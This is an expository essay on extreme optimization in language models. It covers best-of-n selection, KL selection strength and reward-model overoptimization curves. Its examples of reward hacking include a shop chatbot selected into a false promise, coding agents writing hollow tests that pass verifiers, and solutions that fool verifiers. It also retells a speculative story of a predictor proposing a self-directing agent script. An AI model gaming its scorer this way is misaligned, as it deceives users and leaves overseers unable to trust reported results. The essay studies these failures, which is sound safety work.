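# Do test-time search and planning agents bring back extreme optimization?

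## What is extreme optimization, and why were pretrained models thought to avoid it?

In AI safety, optimization means selecting, from many possible options, the ones that score high on some measure. It becomes extreme when the selected options score so high that they no longer resemble ordinary ones. Much of the writing on advanced AI from before large language models existed assumed that a capable system would have an objective, search over everything it could do, and carry out the highest-scoring option. Language models seemed to work differently. Developers first train them to predict text, a stage known as pretraining, and the resulting model continues a piece of writing in a plausible way rather than searching all possible texts for the best one.

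Developers have since added a good deal of selection back on top of pretraining. They draw many answers and keep the best, run tree searches, train models further against automatic checkers, and run models as agents for long stretches. Some of this happens in training and some at test time, when the model is in use. In April 2025 Nathan Lambert, who writes about how labs train language models, titled a post on OpenAI's o3 model "Over-optimization is back and weirder than ever". Whether it is back depends on how hard these methods select and what they select for.

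### The top of a satisfaction score

Suppose an online shop uses a language model to answer its customers, and a customer wants to return a worn pair of shoes after the deadline. The shop's true goal, meaning what the people setting the task want, includes correct information, decent treatment, no ruinous costs and no lies. Nobody at the shop has written all of that down. The shop can measure a satisfaction rating from one to five, and this is the proxy, the score used for selection. No customer will rate ten thousand draft replies, so the shop trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict the rating in place of human judgement. Say the possible replies fall into four kinds.

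| Reply | Share of the model's drafts | Predicted rating | What the shop gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains the deadline and suggests a repair | 60% | 3.6 | Honest and cheap |
| The same, with an apology and a small voucher | 37.99% | 4.1 | Honest, fairly cheap |
| Full refund, against the shop's rules | 2% | 4.7 | A happy customer and a loss |
| Promises free shoes for life, which the shop does not offer | 0.01% | 4.9 | A lie that comes out within the week |

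The shares in the second column are the base distribution, meaning the probabilities a model gives its outputs before any selection. A single draft is an acceptable reply 98% of the time. The argmax, the option with the highest score, is the promise of free shoes for life. Choosing the best of several drafts falls between these two. If the shop draws 100 drafts and keeps the one with the best predicted rating, it keeps a refund or a false promise about 87% of the time. With 10,000 drafts, it keeps the false promise about 63% of the time.

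That promise is an exploit, an output that scores well through a fault in the proxy and does not serve the true goal. Reward hacking, which many papers call specification gaming, means finding and using exploits, whether in training or in deployment. Replacing the reward model with a verifier (a procedure, usually a program, that checks an output and returns a pass or a score) changes the kind of fault but does not remove the problem. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that has to maximize test coverage and can write tests that run every line but check nothing. The paper also reports 2,243 agent runs with hollow implementations, code that passes the verifier without doing the job.

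Eliezer Yudkowsky named the general pattern in *Edge instantiation*. The hypothesis is that for most objectives anyone might write down or teach, the maximum lies at an edge of the solution space and looks like a weird extreme to the people who set the objective. The standard example is a machine whose goal is to make as many smiling faces as possible. Smaller faces allow a higher count, so the best plan by that measure fills the universe with microscopic smileys. The mechanism, which Yudkowsky credits to the computer scientist Stuart Russell, is that maximizing some aspects of a solution tends to push every unconstrained aspect, such as honesty in the shop example, to an extreme value.

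This problem goes beyond ambiguous instructions. Carrying out an ambiguous instruction at random would usually give a middling result, whereas maximizing over the same instruction gives an extreme one. Forbidding one bad result doesn't fix this, because the maximizer then picks the next one. None of this requires malice. *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search*, an older essay, first imagines a malicious AI that designs terrible worlds to pass a simple checklist. It then removes the AI and points out that those worlds are already among the possible ones, so an unconstrained search through all possible worlds can find them anyway.

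Yudkowsky adds that an agent with few options can look well behaved, because the highest-scoring of a few options is often ordinary. This matters for search because the same scoring rule can pick a different option when there are more to choose from.

### Why one sample is not a maximum

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, the software draws one at random according to those probabilities, and the drawn token joins the text. The probability of a whole reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the steps:

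$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_t p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

This formula doesn't include what happens after somebody reads the reply. A draft that would please more customers gets extra probability for that only to the extent that the people who wrote the training text tended to write such drafts.

Users can switch the randomness off and always take the most probable next token, which is known as greedy decoding or temperature zero. This is an argmax, but only over the next token. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) defines $V^*(x,T)$ as the highest log-probability that any continuation of length $T$ reaches. Finding it means adding each candidate token's log-probability to the value of the best text that could follow, then taking the largest sum. Greedy decoding sets the value of the following text to zero, so it can miss the most probable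 whole reply.

In *MAP's not dead yet*, Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) ran an exact search for the most probable whole reply from several models. For LLaMA-7B, an open model with no training in following instructions, that reply was an empty string for 70.7% of 1,000 prompts, although people had long been sampling sensible text from such models. For two versions with instruction training, the figures were 16% and 7.7%.

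The explanation is arithmetic and would hold even for a perfectly trained model. Suppose there are $2^{100}$ equally good abstracts for a scientific paper, and a small fraction $\epsilon$ of the training examples is split evenly among ten pieces of junk. Each good abstract then has a probability of about $2^{-100}$, while each piece of junk has $\epsilon/10$, so junk is the most probable output unless $\epsilon$ is below $7.9 \times 10^{-30}$. If one example in a trillion is junk, sampling produces junk about once in a trillion draws, but the argmax is junk every time. The highest-scoring output can therefore be strange even when the rest of the distribution is fine, and here the score is probability itself. An argmax can still be harmless if the set of options is well chosen. Yoshida and colleagues also found that, for some of the smaller models, the most probable text of a fixed and sufficient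 length was nearly always fluent.

Several people have argued that AIs that imitate humans are safer than AIs that maximize an outcome. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few humans would let everyone die if they had it. A system that took control and let everyone die would be a very poor imitation of a human, and training pushes an imitator away from behavior that is so easy to tell from a human's. Steven Byrnes, who is otherwise very pessimistic, grants part of this in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026). Byrnes says an AI can do impressive things either because it searches for actions that bring about some result or because it has learned to do what skilled humans do. The first kind of AI takes "it's good if the human is happy" and maximizes the probability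 that the human is happy, by drugging them if necessary. Byrnes thinks language models get nearly all their abilities from learning to do what humans do.

A commenter replied to Byrnes that reinforcement learning (training by reward for results) makes up a growing share of these models' training, which weakens any claim that relies on imitation. Cohen and Hutter's argument has the same weakness, because it covers a system that imitates but supports few conclusions about a system in which something else picks among many imitations.

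### Direct and amortized optimization

The researcher Beren Millidge proposed a vocabulary for this contrast, which *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"*, a summary by the pseudonymous writer DragonGod, did much to lay out. Direct optimization works out an answer on the spot, by searching for whatever scores best in the situation at hand. For a situation $x$, a set of options $A$ and a score $R$:

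$$a^*_{\text{direct}}(x) = \arg\max_{a \in A} R(a, x)$$

Amortized optimization does its work beforehand. Training adjusts the parameters $\phi$ of a function $f_\phi$ until, across a dataset $D$ of situations paired with good answers, its outputs have a low error $L$:

$$\phi^* = \arg\min_\phi \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,a^*) \sim D}\left[ L(a^*, f_\phi(x)) \right]$$

At run time there is nothing left to maximize. The system computes $f_{\phi^*}(x)$ and returns it. The name comes from accounting: training is expensive, and every later use spreads the cost a little thinner. (Millidge wrote both lines in the notation of Bayesian inference, with the parameters of a probability distribution in place of the answer $a$. The structure is the same.)

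In chess, a direct optimizer such as a tree-search program needs only the rules and a lot of computing power, and it improves as the search gets larger. An amortized player must first be trained on millions of games. With unlimited computing power, the direct optimizer would find the true argmax of its score, so adding computing power can take it arbitrarily far from anything it did before. The amortized optimizer would arrive at the best possible description of its training data, so adding computing power makes it copy that data more faithfully. The safety concern then shifts to what the dataset contains and how the learned function behaves on unfamiliar inputs.

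The distinction between direct and amortized optimization is less sharp than the formulas suggest. DragonGod treats the two as ends of a spectrum, with humans somewhere in between, and commenters under the summary question the distinction further. One notes that a transformer (the kind of network behind language models) also performs an argmax at temperature zero. It does, but only over the probability of the next token, a score that doesn't measure outcomes. A better objection is that a model can learn a standard search algorithm from data, so amortized training can produce a direct optimizer inside the model. Another commenter points to MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which plans even though its parts are learned functions.

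Hybrids of this sort are where the argument really lives. In AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, a learned network proposes promising moves and a tree search spends its effort on those. Drawing $n$ replies from a language model and keeping the best has the same shape:

$$a = \arg\max_{a_i \in \{a_1, \dots, a_n\}} R(a_i, x), \qquad a_i \sim p_\phi(\cdot \mid x)$$

Amortized optimization generates the proposals, and direct optimization chooses among them. An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture makes a similar distinction, putting learning under "amortized inference" and best-of-n, beam search, tree search and chain-of-thought reasoning under "search".

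Millidge later argued, in the comments under Alex Turner's *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, that AI systems will end up as such hybrids and that most of the danger lies there, more than in scaling up pure generative models. Turner was not persuaded, noting that direct optimization had not worked at scale in the past and questioning why that would change. Turner proposed calling a planning agent "reward-driven" if it is effective and most of its optimization comes from the search rather than from the learned judgement that guides the search. AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, was still extremely good with its tree search switched off. But another commenter in the thread observed that a frozen Go model with a large enough search budget can beat the same model without search at any desired rate. Both observations are correct, so the balance between search and learned judgement has to be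 measured. The usual measure is selection strength, which is how far selection moves outputs from the base distribution.

### A search that runs through a predictor

*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer Veedrac, gives the best-known story in which a pure predictor is dangerous, or nearly so, without any search attached. Veedrac starts by granting most of the reasons to think the model is safe. It is a text predictor with no wants, no memory between calls, no knowledge of its own hardware, and about ten seconds' worth of coherent human thought per step.

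A language model's owner asks it for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. The owner asks for a better way. The model replies with a short shell script that prompts a language model to list ideas for getting paperclips, prompts it again for code to carry out each idea, and runs the code. The model can give this answer without a hidden motive. It only has to account for the fact that language models can write simple programs, and that a helpful expert would know this.

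In the story, the owner reads the script and does not run it. Veedrac then asks what would have happened otherwise. The script might crash or place a dozen silly orders. Or one of the calls might return a suggestion to coordinate the scattered attempts, and the next a program that rewrites the parent script to do so. A later call might add a database of results, and some branches might shut down others that duplicate their work. The underlying model would be no cleverer than before. The selection for paperclips would be "evolving around the model", in Veedrac's phrase, through a structure of prompts that generate further prompts.

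The weak point is the second reply, which requires a predictor whose answers are much better than the text it learned from. Veedrac admits that nothing in training aimed for that, and a model that samples likely text will mostly keep suggesting shops. The later steps are also speculative, with no estimate of how often such a script would organize itself and how often it would fail. The structural claim still holds despite these objections. A loop that repeatedly calls a harmless component, keeps what works and acts on it may not be harmless itself. The safeguard in 2022 was an owner who declined to run the code, but developers now build agents specifically to run it.

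Six such additions matter here. Parallel sampling draws many independent outputs and keeps one, and is called best-of-n when the proxy score determines which one is kept. Tree search extends several partial answers and drops the weak ones, while evolutionary search alters and recombines finished candidates over many rounds. *Self-Improving Language Models with Bidirectional Evolutionary Search* (2026) names best-of-n and tree search as the two dominant methods, and notes that effective search depends on how accurate and fine-grained the verifier is. Reinforcement learning with verifiers checks outputs during training and makes the model more likely to produce high-scoring ones.

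In long reasoning, the model tries and discards approaches within a single stretch of text. Wolf, Wies and Shashua (2026), in *When Does In-Context Search Help?*, model this as a search in which the base model supplies the starting probabilities and the model's own criticism updates them. In their analysis, the search can solve problems that a single attempt almost never solves, provided the criticism reliably locates early mistakes. Otherwise, it has no lasting advantage over drawing samples in parallel. Finally, agents run the model in a loop with tools, where it acts, looks at the result and acts again. Whether agents maximize anything is disputed.

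### Stronger, more extreme, worse

People who discuss this subject tend to reason that selection is getting stronger, so results will get more extreme, and therefore worse. These are three separate claims, and either inference can fail.

Stronger search does not always produce more extreme results. If the task is a sum and the verifier compares the output with the correct total, a stronger search finds that total more often, but no other output scores higher. For a search to produce extreme results, either the score must keep rising as outputs become more extreme or the verifier must have a fault, and the search must also be able to reach extreme outputs.

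In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) describe the world by several attributes that people care about, under a limit on resources, and give a machine a proxy that covers only some of them. Their first theorem proves edge instantiation in this model. If the optimization converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. They immediately add that this "may not even be suboptimal".

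Their example is a recommendation system with four attributes: ad revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is the sum of all four, but the proxy counts only the first two. No attribute can fall below zero, and their squares can add up to at most 100. If the system starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), utility is 16 and the proxy is 2. Optimizing the proxy can first take the system to (5, 5, 5, 5), where utility reaches its maximum of 20, and then to about (7.1, 7.1, 0, 0), where the proxy reaches its maximum but utility is down to 14.1. The second part of that path is overoptimization, because the proxy keeps rising while utility falls. If the system instead starts as a poorly run site at (2, 2, 2, 2), with a utility of 8, moving to the same end point raises utility to 14.1.

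Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell need two more conditions to show that the outcome can be arbitrarily bad, rather than just extreme. For every level of utility, the feasible states at or above that level must form a closed and bounded set, and the lowest possible value of an omitted attribute, such as community well-being, must be low enough.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) models an optimizer with adjustable power $k$. At $k=0$ it leaves the starting probabilities unchanged, and as $k$ grows it concentrates probability on the states the agent values most. One version multiplies the starting probability of each state $x$ by $e^{k g(x)}$, where $g(x)$ is the agent's value for that state, then rescales the results to sum to 1. The paper applies this framework to a railway junction with four switch settings. People value three of them at 0.9,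 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, which makes two trains collide, at 0. The agent assigns the same values to the first three but values the collision at 1. If all four settings start out equally likely, expected human value is 0.50 at $k=0$, 0.26 at $k=10$ and under 0.01 at $k=50$, while the agent's own expected value rises from 0.75 to nearly 1.

One wrong entry out of four was enough, and Cross and colleagues prove that in a finite world where people regard no state as perfect, a single wrong entry always leaves room for a value function that leads to the worst state. If people regard some states as perfect, the tolerance for error grows with the number of those states. The theorem shows that a harmful value function can pass a test of the agent's values, but not how likely this is. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly notes that a positive correlation between proxy and target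 under ordinary conditions does not mean that the policy that maximizes one maximizes the other, nor does it mean that stronger optimization always hurts.

The starting probabilities also matter a lot. If the collision starts with a probability of one in a million and the best setting has nearly all the rest, $k$ has to reach about 138 before the two are equally likely. The theorem still holds, because it concerns the limit as $k$ goes to infinity, but a search with a finite budget may never reach a $k$ large enough for the collision to become likely.

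## How strongly does picking the best of n samples select?

Best-of-$n$ is the easiest of these searches to analyze because its choice depends only on the order of the scores. If the shop's reward model doubled every predicted rating, it would still pick the same draft.

That makes it possible to ignore the scores and work with ranks. Let a draft's rank $u$ be the share of the base distribution that scores below it, so a draft with $u = 0.99$ beats 99% of what the model would write. If scores never tie, the rank of a single draft is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever the score measures. The best of $n$ drafts ranks below $u$ only if all $n$ of them do, which has probability $u^n$. Differentiating gives the probability density of the winner's rank:

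$$p_n(u) = n u^{n-1}$$

The winner's rank is uniformly distributed for $n = 1$ and concentrates near the top as $n$ grows. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) points out that at $n = 64$, about half of the winners come from the top 1% of ranks ($1 - 0.99^{64} \approx 47\%$). The winner's average rank is $n/(n+1)$, so the best of 4 beats a new sample 80% of the time, and the best of 100 beats one 99% of the time.

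The same reasoning works for a finite list of possible outputs. Let $F(y)$ be the probability that a single draw scores no higher than output $y$, and $F^-(y)$ the probability that it scores strictly lower. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, show that best-of-$n$ returns $y$ with probability

$$\pi^{(n)}(y) = F(y)^n - F^-(y)^n$$

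In the shop example, 97.99% of drafts are honest and score below both the refund and the false promise. The chance that all 100 drafts are honest is $0.9799^{100}$, or 13%, which leaves the 87% chance of a bad reply given earlier.

### Selection strength in nats and bits

The usual measure of selection strength is KL divergence, which compares the distribution after selection, $q$, with the base distribution, $p$. It is the average of $\log(q(y)/p(y))$ over outputs $y$ drawn from $q$. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

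A blog post from OpenAI gives a helpful way to read the number. Suppose someone keeps drawing until an output lands in some chosen subset. The KL divergence is then minus the logarithm of the subset's base probability, so picking from the top half costs one bit and picking from the top thousandth costs about ten. Best-of-$n$ does something like taking the top $1/n$ of outputs, which suggests $\log n$. The exact value comes from the density of the winner's rank:

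$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\left(n u^{n-1}\right) du = \log n + (n-1)\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log u \, du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The last integral equals $-1/n$. The correction is never more than one nat. It arises because best-of-$n$ doesn't strictly select from the top $1/n$, and for large $n$ the winner falls outside that range about 37% of the time.

| Draws $n$ | Selection strength (nats) | Selection strength (bits) | Expected top score if scores are normal (standard deviations above the mean) |
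|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.92 | 1.0 |
| 64 | 3.2 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 8.5 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 | 18.5 | 4.9 |

Once $n$ is large, each doubling of $n$ adds about one bit of optimization. Reaching 10 nats takes around 60,000 samples, and OpenAI concludes that best-of-$n$ suits only small amounts of optimization. Few people would pay for 60,000 replies to get one, although Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) went that far in one experiment in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

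Many papers treated $\log n - (n-1)/n$ as the exact KL divergence for any language model. Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound. Their simplest counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. Best-of-$n$ returns the better one with probability $1 - 2^{-n}$, and the KL divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, or one bit, while the formula gives 8.5 bits at $n = 1{,}000$.

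Mroueh (2024) explains in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* that for the formula to be exact, each score must correspond to a single output and the scores must vary continuously, without ties or gaps. Text is discrete, so for a language model the formula is always a bound, though often a very good one. Beirami and colleagues show that if no single output has a probability above $\delta$, the error is at most $2n(n-1)\delta$. For a long reply whose most likely wording has a probability of one in a trillion, this is about two millionths of a nat at $n = 1{,}000$. But for a question like "What is the capital of France?", where the model gives nearly the same answer every time, the formula is already well off at $n = 20$.

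Ties matter most with pass/fail verifiers. Suppose a coding model passes a test suite one time in ten and the developer picks at random among the programs that pass. Selection strength can't exceed $\log 10$, or 2.3 nats, however many programs the model writes, because the search can at most discard the failures. With 50 programs, the chance that at least one passes is already 99.5%, so writing more changes almost nothing.

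### How far the top score climbs

The last column of the table shows how extreme the winning score gets, assuming that scores follow a normal distribution. There is a short proof that it can't grow quickly. Let $M$ be the largest of $n$ draws $X_1, \dots, X_n$, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For any positive $s$,

$$e^{s\,\mathbb{E}[M]} \le \mathbb{E}\left[e^{sM}\right] \le \sum_{i=1}^n \mathbb{E}\left[e^{sX_i}\right] = n e^{s^2/2}$$

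The first step is Jensen's inequality, and the second holds because the largest term in a sum of positive terms is no bigger than the sum. Taking logarithms gives $\mathbb{E}[M] \le (\log n)/s + s/2$, and choosing $s = \sqrt{2 \log n}$ makes the right-hand side as small as possible:

$$\mathbb{E}[M] \le \sqrt{2 \log n}$$

Nobel (2023), in *Gaussian Extreme Values*, gives this bound and notes that it holds even if the draws are not independent. For independent draws, the ratio of the true average maximum to the bound tends to 1 as $n$ grows, but slowly. DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov (2014), in *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions*, computed the true average as 2.25 standard deviations at 50 draws, where the bound is 2.80, and 4.86 at a million, where the bound is 5.26. They urge people to stop using the bound as an estimate unless $n$ is "fantastically large". At 100 draws, the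 true average is about 2.5 and the bound is 3.0.

The top score rises without limit, but very slowly. Going from a million draws to a billion raises the expected top score only from 4.86 to 6.09. A cleverer method couldn't do much better with the same number of nats. Mroueh proves that if the base scores have tails no thicker than a normal distribution's, no selection method can raise the average score by more than $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$ standard deviations. For a million draws, or 12.8 nats, that limit is 5.1, close to the 4.86 that best-of-$n$ reaches.

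The slow growth depends on thin tails. *Impact of Rankings and Personalized Recommendations in Marketplaces* (2025) works out the expected maximum of $n$ draws for several kinds of tail. For a Pareto tail, where the chance of exceeding $x$ falls off as $x^{-\alpha}$ (with $\alpha > 1$), the expected maximum grows as $n^{1/\alpha}$. With $\alpha = 2$, taking a hundred times as many draws makes it ten times as high. If scores have an upper limit, such as five on a rating scale, the maximum can't exceed that limit however many samples are drawn. A developer can check which case applies by plotting the scores of a few thousand samples, although few of them will fall in the far tail, where the difference matters most.

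### No output becomes more than n times as likely

Best-of-$n$ can return an output only if at least one of the $n$ draws produced it. If the output has base probability $p$, then

$$\Pr(\text{returned}) \le 1 - (1-p)^n \le np$$

This argument doesn't depend on the proxy, so the ceiling holds even if the scorer is broken or an attacker designed it. It also holds for whole categories of output, which are usually what matters, since the shop's model could word a false promise in thousands of ways. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, use the same ceiling as a property of ordinary best-of-$n$, and *ExpBoN* (2026) proves it for a variant that adds random noise to the scores before choosing.

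This is a better safety guarantee than people usually get. If disastrous replies have a total base probability of $p = 10^{-12}$, the best of 1,000 samples is disastrous at most once in a billion times. But relying on the guarantee requires knowing $p$, and nobody can measure a probability that small by sampling. The guarantee also applies to each reply separately, so a service that sends a billion replies should still expect up to one disaster. Finally, it covers only a single round of independent draws, and a search that builds each round on the samples kept from the last can exceed the bound.

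The shop's false promise reaches or nearly reaches the ceiling. It has a base probability of 1 in 10,000 and always gets the top score, so best-of-$n$ returns it whenever it appears among the drafts.

| Draws $n$ | Chance that the shop sends the false promise | Times as likely as in a single draft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 1 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 99.5 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 952 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 6,321 |
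| 100,000 | 99.995% | 10,000 |

The risk grows in proportion to $n$ at first, then levels off once $n$ passes $1/p$, because a probability can't exceed 1. Most of the change happens between 1,000 and 100,000 draws, so a test at a small $n$ gives little warning. If the shop tries out the system at $n = 100$ and reads 50 of its replies, there is a 61% chance that none contains the false promise, even though most replies would contain it at $n = 10{,}000$.

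Gui and colleagues prove a general version of this. If two reward models' outputs are equally good on average at every rank outside the top fraction $\delta$, switching from one model to the other can change the average true result of best-of-$n$ by at most $1 - (1-\delta)^n$ times the full range of possible results. A fault in the top 0.01% of ranks therefore has almost no effect until $n$ approaches 10,000, and it would hardly change the score on an ordinary accuracy benchmark, which averages over all ranks. Whether the true result gets worse at that point depends on the outputs in those top ranks.

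### How far this is from a true argmax

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, notes that a language model normally gives every possible string a positive probability, unless the software cuts off unlikely tokens. With unlimited draws, best-of-$n$ would therefore find the argmax over all strings. With any practical number of draws, it usually doesn't come close to that argmax.

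Suppose a faulty reward model gives its highest score to one particular string of 20 unrelated tokens, and the language model assigns each of those tokens a probability of 1 in 100,000 given the tokens before it. The string's probability is then $10^{-100}$. A true argmax would always return it, but the best of a million draws would return it with a probability of at most $10^{-94}$. In the table's units, always returning that string takes 230 nats of selection, and taking the best of a million draws provides 12.8.

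The gap widens as outputs get longer. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, study a simplified model of text where the score sums contributions from neighboring parts. They let the number of draws grow as $e^{m\delta}$ to maintain a selection strength of $\delta$ nats per token over $m$ tokens. Even a mild 0.1 nats per token over a 200-token reply would take $e^{20}$, or about 485 million drafts. On long outputs, best-of-$n$ can choose between whole approaches, but it can't optimize every word for score.

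The exploits to worry about at this stage are therefore those the model already produces occasionally. A large sampling budget can find a false promise that appears once in 10,000 samples, but not a magic string with probability $10^{-100}$. The argument from extreme optimization, taken literally, was mostly about outputs like the magic string.

### What selection strength leaves out

KL divergence is an average, so it can stay small while a rare and serious risk grows. Beirami and colleagues give an example with five outputs, where the highest-scoring one has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the other four share the rest equally. At $n = 100$ the KL divergence is about 1.4 nats, almost all of it from choosing the best of the four common outputs. The rare output has become 100 times as likely but contributes less than 0.05 nats.

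KL divergence also doesn't show the direction of the selection. Gao and colleagues note that a model can change in ways unrelated to the score, which adds KL divergence without improving the score, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behavior a lot and add little. OpenAI's post warns that "not all nats are equal", and Gao and colleagues advise against using KL divergence to compare different optimization methods.

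Most importantly, selection strength doesn't measure how good the selected output is. Wahi gives an example with five outputs, whose true values to the user are 0, 0.5, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1. The model produces them with probabilities of 50%, 30%, 16%, 3.5% and 0.5%, for an average value of 0.31. With enough draws, best-of-$n$ always returns the output the scorer rates highest, and the selection strength approaches minus the logarithm of that output's base probability. A perfect scorer rates the third output highest, which gives a selection strength of 1.8 nats and a value of 0.9. One of Wahi's two faulty scorers rates the rarest output highest, which gives 5.3 nats and a value of 0.1. The other rates the most common output highest, which gives 0.69 nats and a value of 0.

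## When does more sampling make the true result worse?

Drawing more samples never lowers the expected proxy score of the selected sample. The true result often improves too at first, but in some settings it then gets worse. OpenAI researchers saw this in 2021 on arithmetic problems that a bright middle-school student could solve.

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained a 6-billion-parameter language model to write solutions. They had it write 100 solutions to each training problem, labeled each one by whether its final answer was right, and trained a second model to predict the label. They called the second model a verifier, but its predictions are learned and sometimes wrong, so it behaves like a reward model. Choosing the solution the verifier scored highest out of 100 let the 6-billion-parameter model slightly outperform a 175-billion-parameter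 model that answered once.

Accuracy improved up to about 400 solutions per problem, or 5 nats of selection, and then fell. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a larger search eventually finds "adversarial solutions that fool the verifier". This is plausible because the labels gave full credit to solutions that reached the right answer through bad reasoning. A verifier much smaller than the model that wrote the solutions also worked well, which they took as a sign that it relied on coarse heuristics. They got more out of large samples by letting the top-ranked solutions vote on the answer. The best number of voters was 3 to 5 with 100 solutions, and about 30 with 3,200.

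### The 2022 curves

Tracing the whole rise and fall takes far more human judgments than most labs can pay for, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They treated its scores as the truth and called it the gold reward model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy reward models (3 million to 3 billion parameters) on those labels. Then they optimized a language model's answers against one of the proxies while tracking the gold score.

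Two formulas fitted the results, one for best-of-$n$ and one for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\, d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d)$$

Here $R$ is the average gold score, in standard deviations above the starting model's average, and $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. $\alpha$ sets how fast the gold score climbs, and $\beta$ sets how fast the gains erode. Each method and each proxy has its own pair of coefficients. The second formula has an infinite slope at $d = 0$, so it can't be right at the very start of training.

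Setting the derivatives to zero gives the peaks. For best-of-$n$, the gain peaks at $\alpha^2/4\beta$ when $d = \alpha/2\beta$, then falls to zero at $d = \alpha/\beta$, which is four times as many nats as at the peak. For reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at $\beta e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ when $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$.

With made-up values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = 2$, a KL divergence of 4 nats, which takes about 150 samples and gains one standard deviation. Drawing ten times as many samples loses only about 6% of that gain, and losing all of it takes around 24 million samples. Oversampling does fairly little harm on this curve because KL divergence grows with the logarithm of $n$.

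Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula after seeing data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger proxies gave higher peak gold scores, and the formula's coefficients changed smoothly with proxy size. The size of the language model mattered less: a 6-billion-parameter model gained less from optimization than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started out better, but both peaked at nearly the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning peaked at a much higher KL divergence than best-of-$n$. When they plotted the gold score against the proxy score, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning peaked higher.

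These curves are averages over many questions, and the gold score on a single question can rise and fall as the number of samples grows. One prompt is a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. The best of 10 answers is "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 describes a tornado, and its proxy score is much higher but its gold score is −0.34. The best of 30,000 is a wordy definition of a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. A person might still prefer "A sponge", but the experiment can't detect that. Gao and colleagues say their setup leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want.

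### Why the curve bends

Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall by itself. Suppose the proxy score is the true score $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed with mean zero. Among outputs with a proxy score of $c$, the average true score is

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X + Z = c] = c \cdot \frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X) + \operatorname{Var}(Z)}$$

If the two variances are equal, half of any gain in proxy score is real. Selection is wasteful in this case, but a higher proxy score still means a higher expected true score. (Noise with much heavier tails than a normal distribution can behave differently, even when training penalizes KL divergence.)

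Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the fall to a second kind of error, in which selection moves outputs away from those the proxy reward model was trained on. If longer answers were always better in its training data, the proxy will keep scoring longer answers higher even after extra length stops helping. On this reading, $\beta$ measures how badly the proxy misscores unusual outputs, and it shrinks as the proxy gets larger.

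Such a decline can happen without a separate reward model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes similar curves for direct preference optimization, which trains a language model directly on human comparisons. The survey also says that retraining the reward model on fresh labels helps, but less each time. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning implies the same pattern. If the coefficients stay the same in each round, spreading the training over $k$ rounds adds $\beta d \log k$ to the final gold score, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from two to four.

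### A race between right and wrong answers

The 2022 formulas describe a decline but can't predict which proxies will show one until someone measures $\alpha$ and $\beta$. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) gives a more direct account for problems where each answer is either right or wrong.

If a model solves a problem with probability $p$, then $n$ samples contain about $np$ correct answers and $n(1-p)$ wrong ones. Best-of-$n$ succeeds only if the highest-scoring correct answer outscores every wrong one. Suppose scores are normally distributed within each group, with mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$ for correct answers and $\mu_w$ and $\sigma_w$ for wrong ones.

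The step from one sample to two depends only on how often a correct answer outscores a wrong one. Call that probability $q$. Two samples succeed if both are correct, or if one is correct and wins, so accuracy changes by

$$p^2 + 2p(1-p)q - p = p(1-p)(2q - 1)$$

This is positive whenever $q$ is above one half, which for normal distributions means $\mu_c > \mu_w$.

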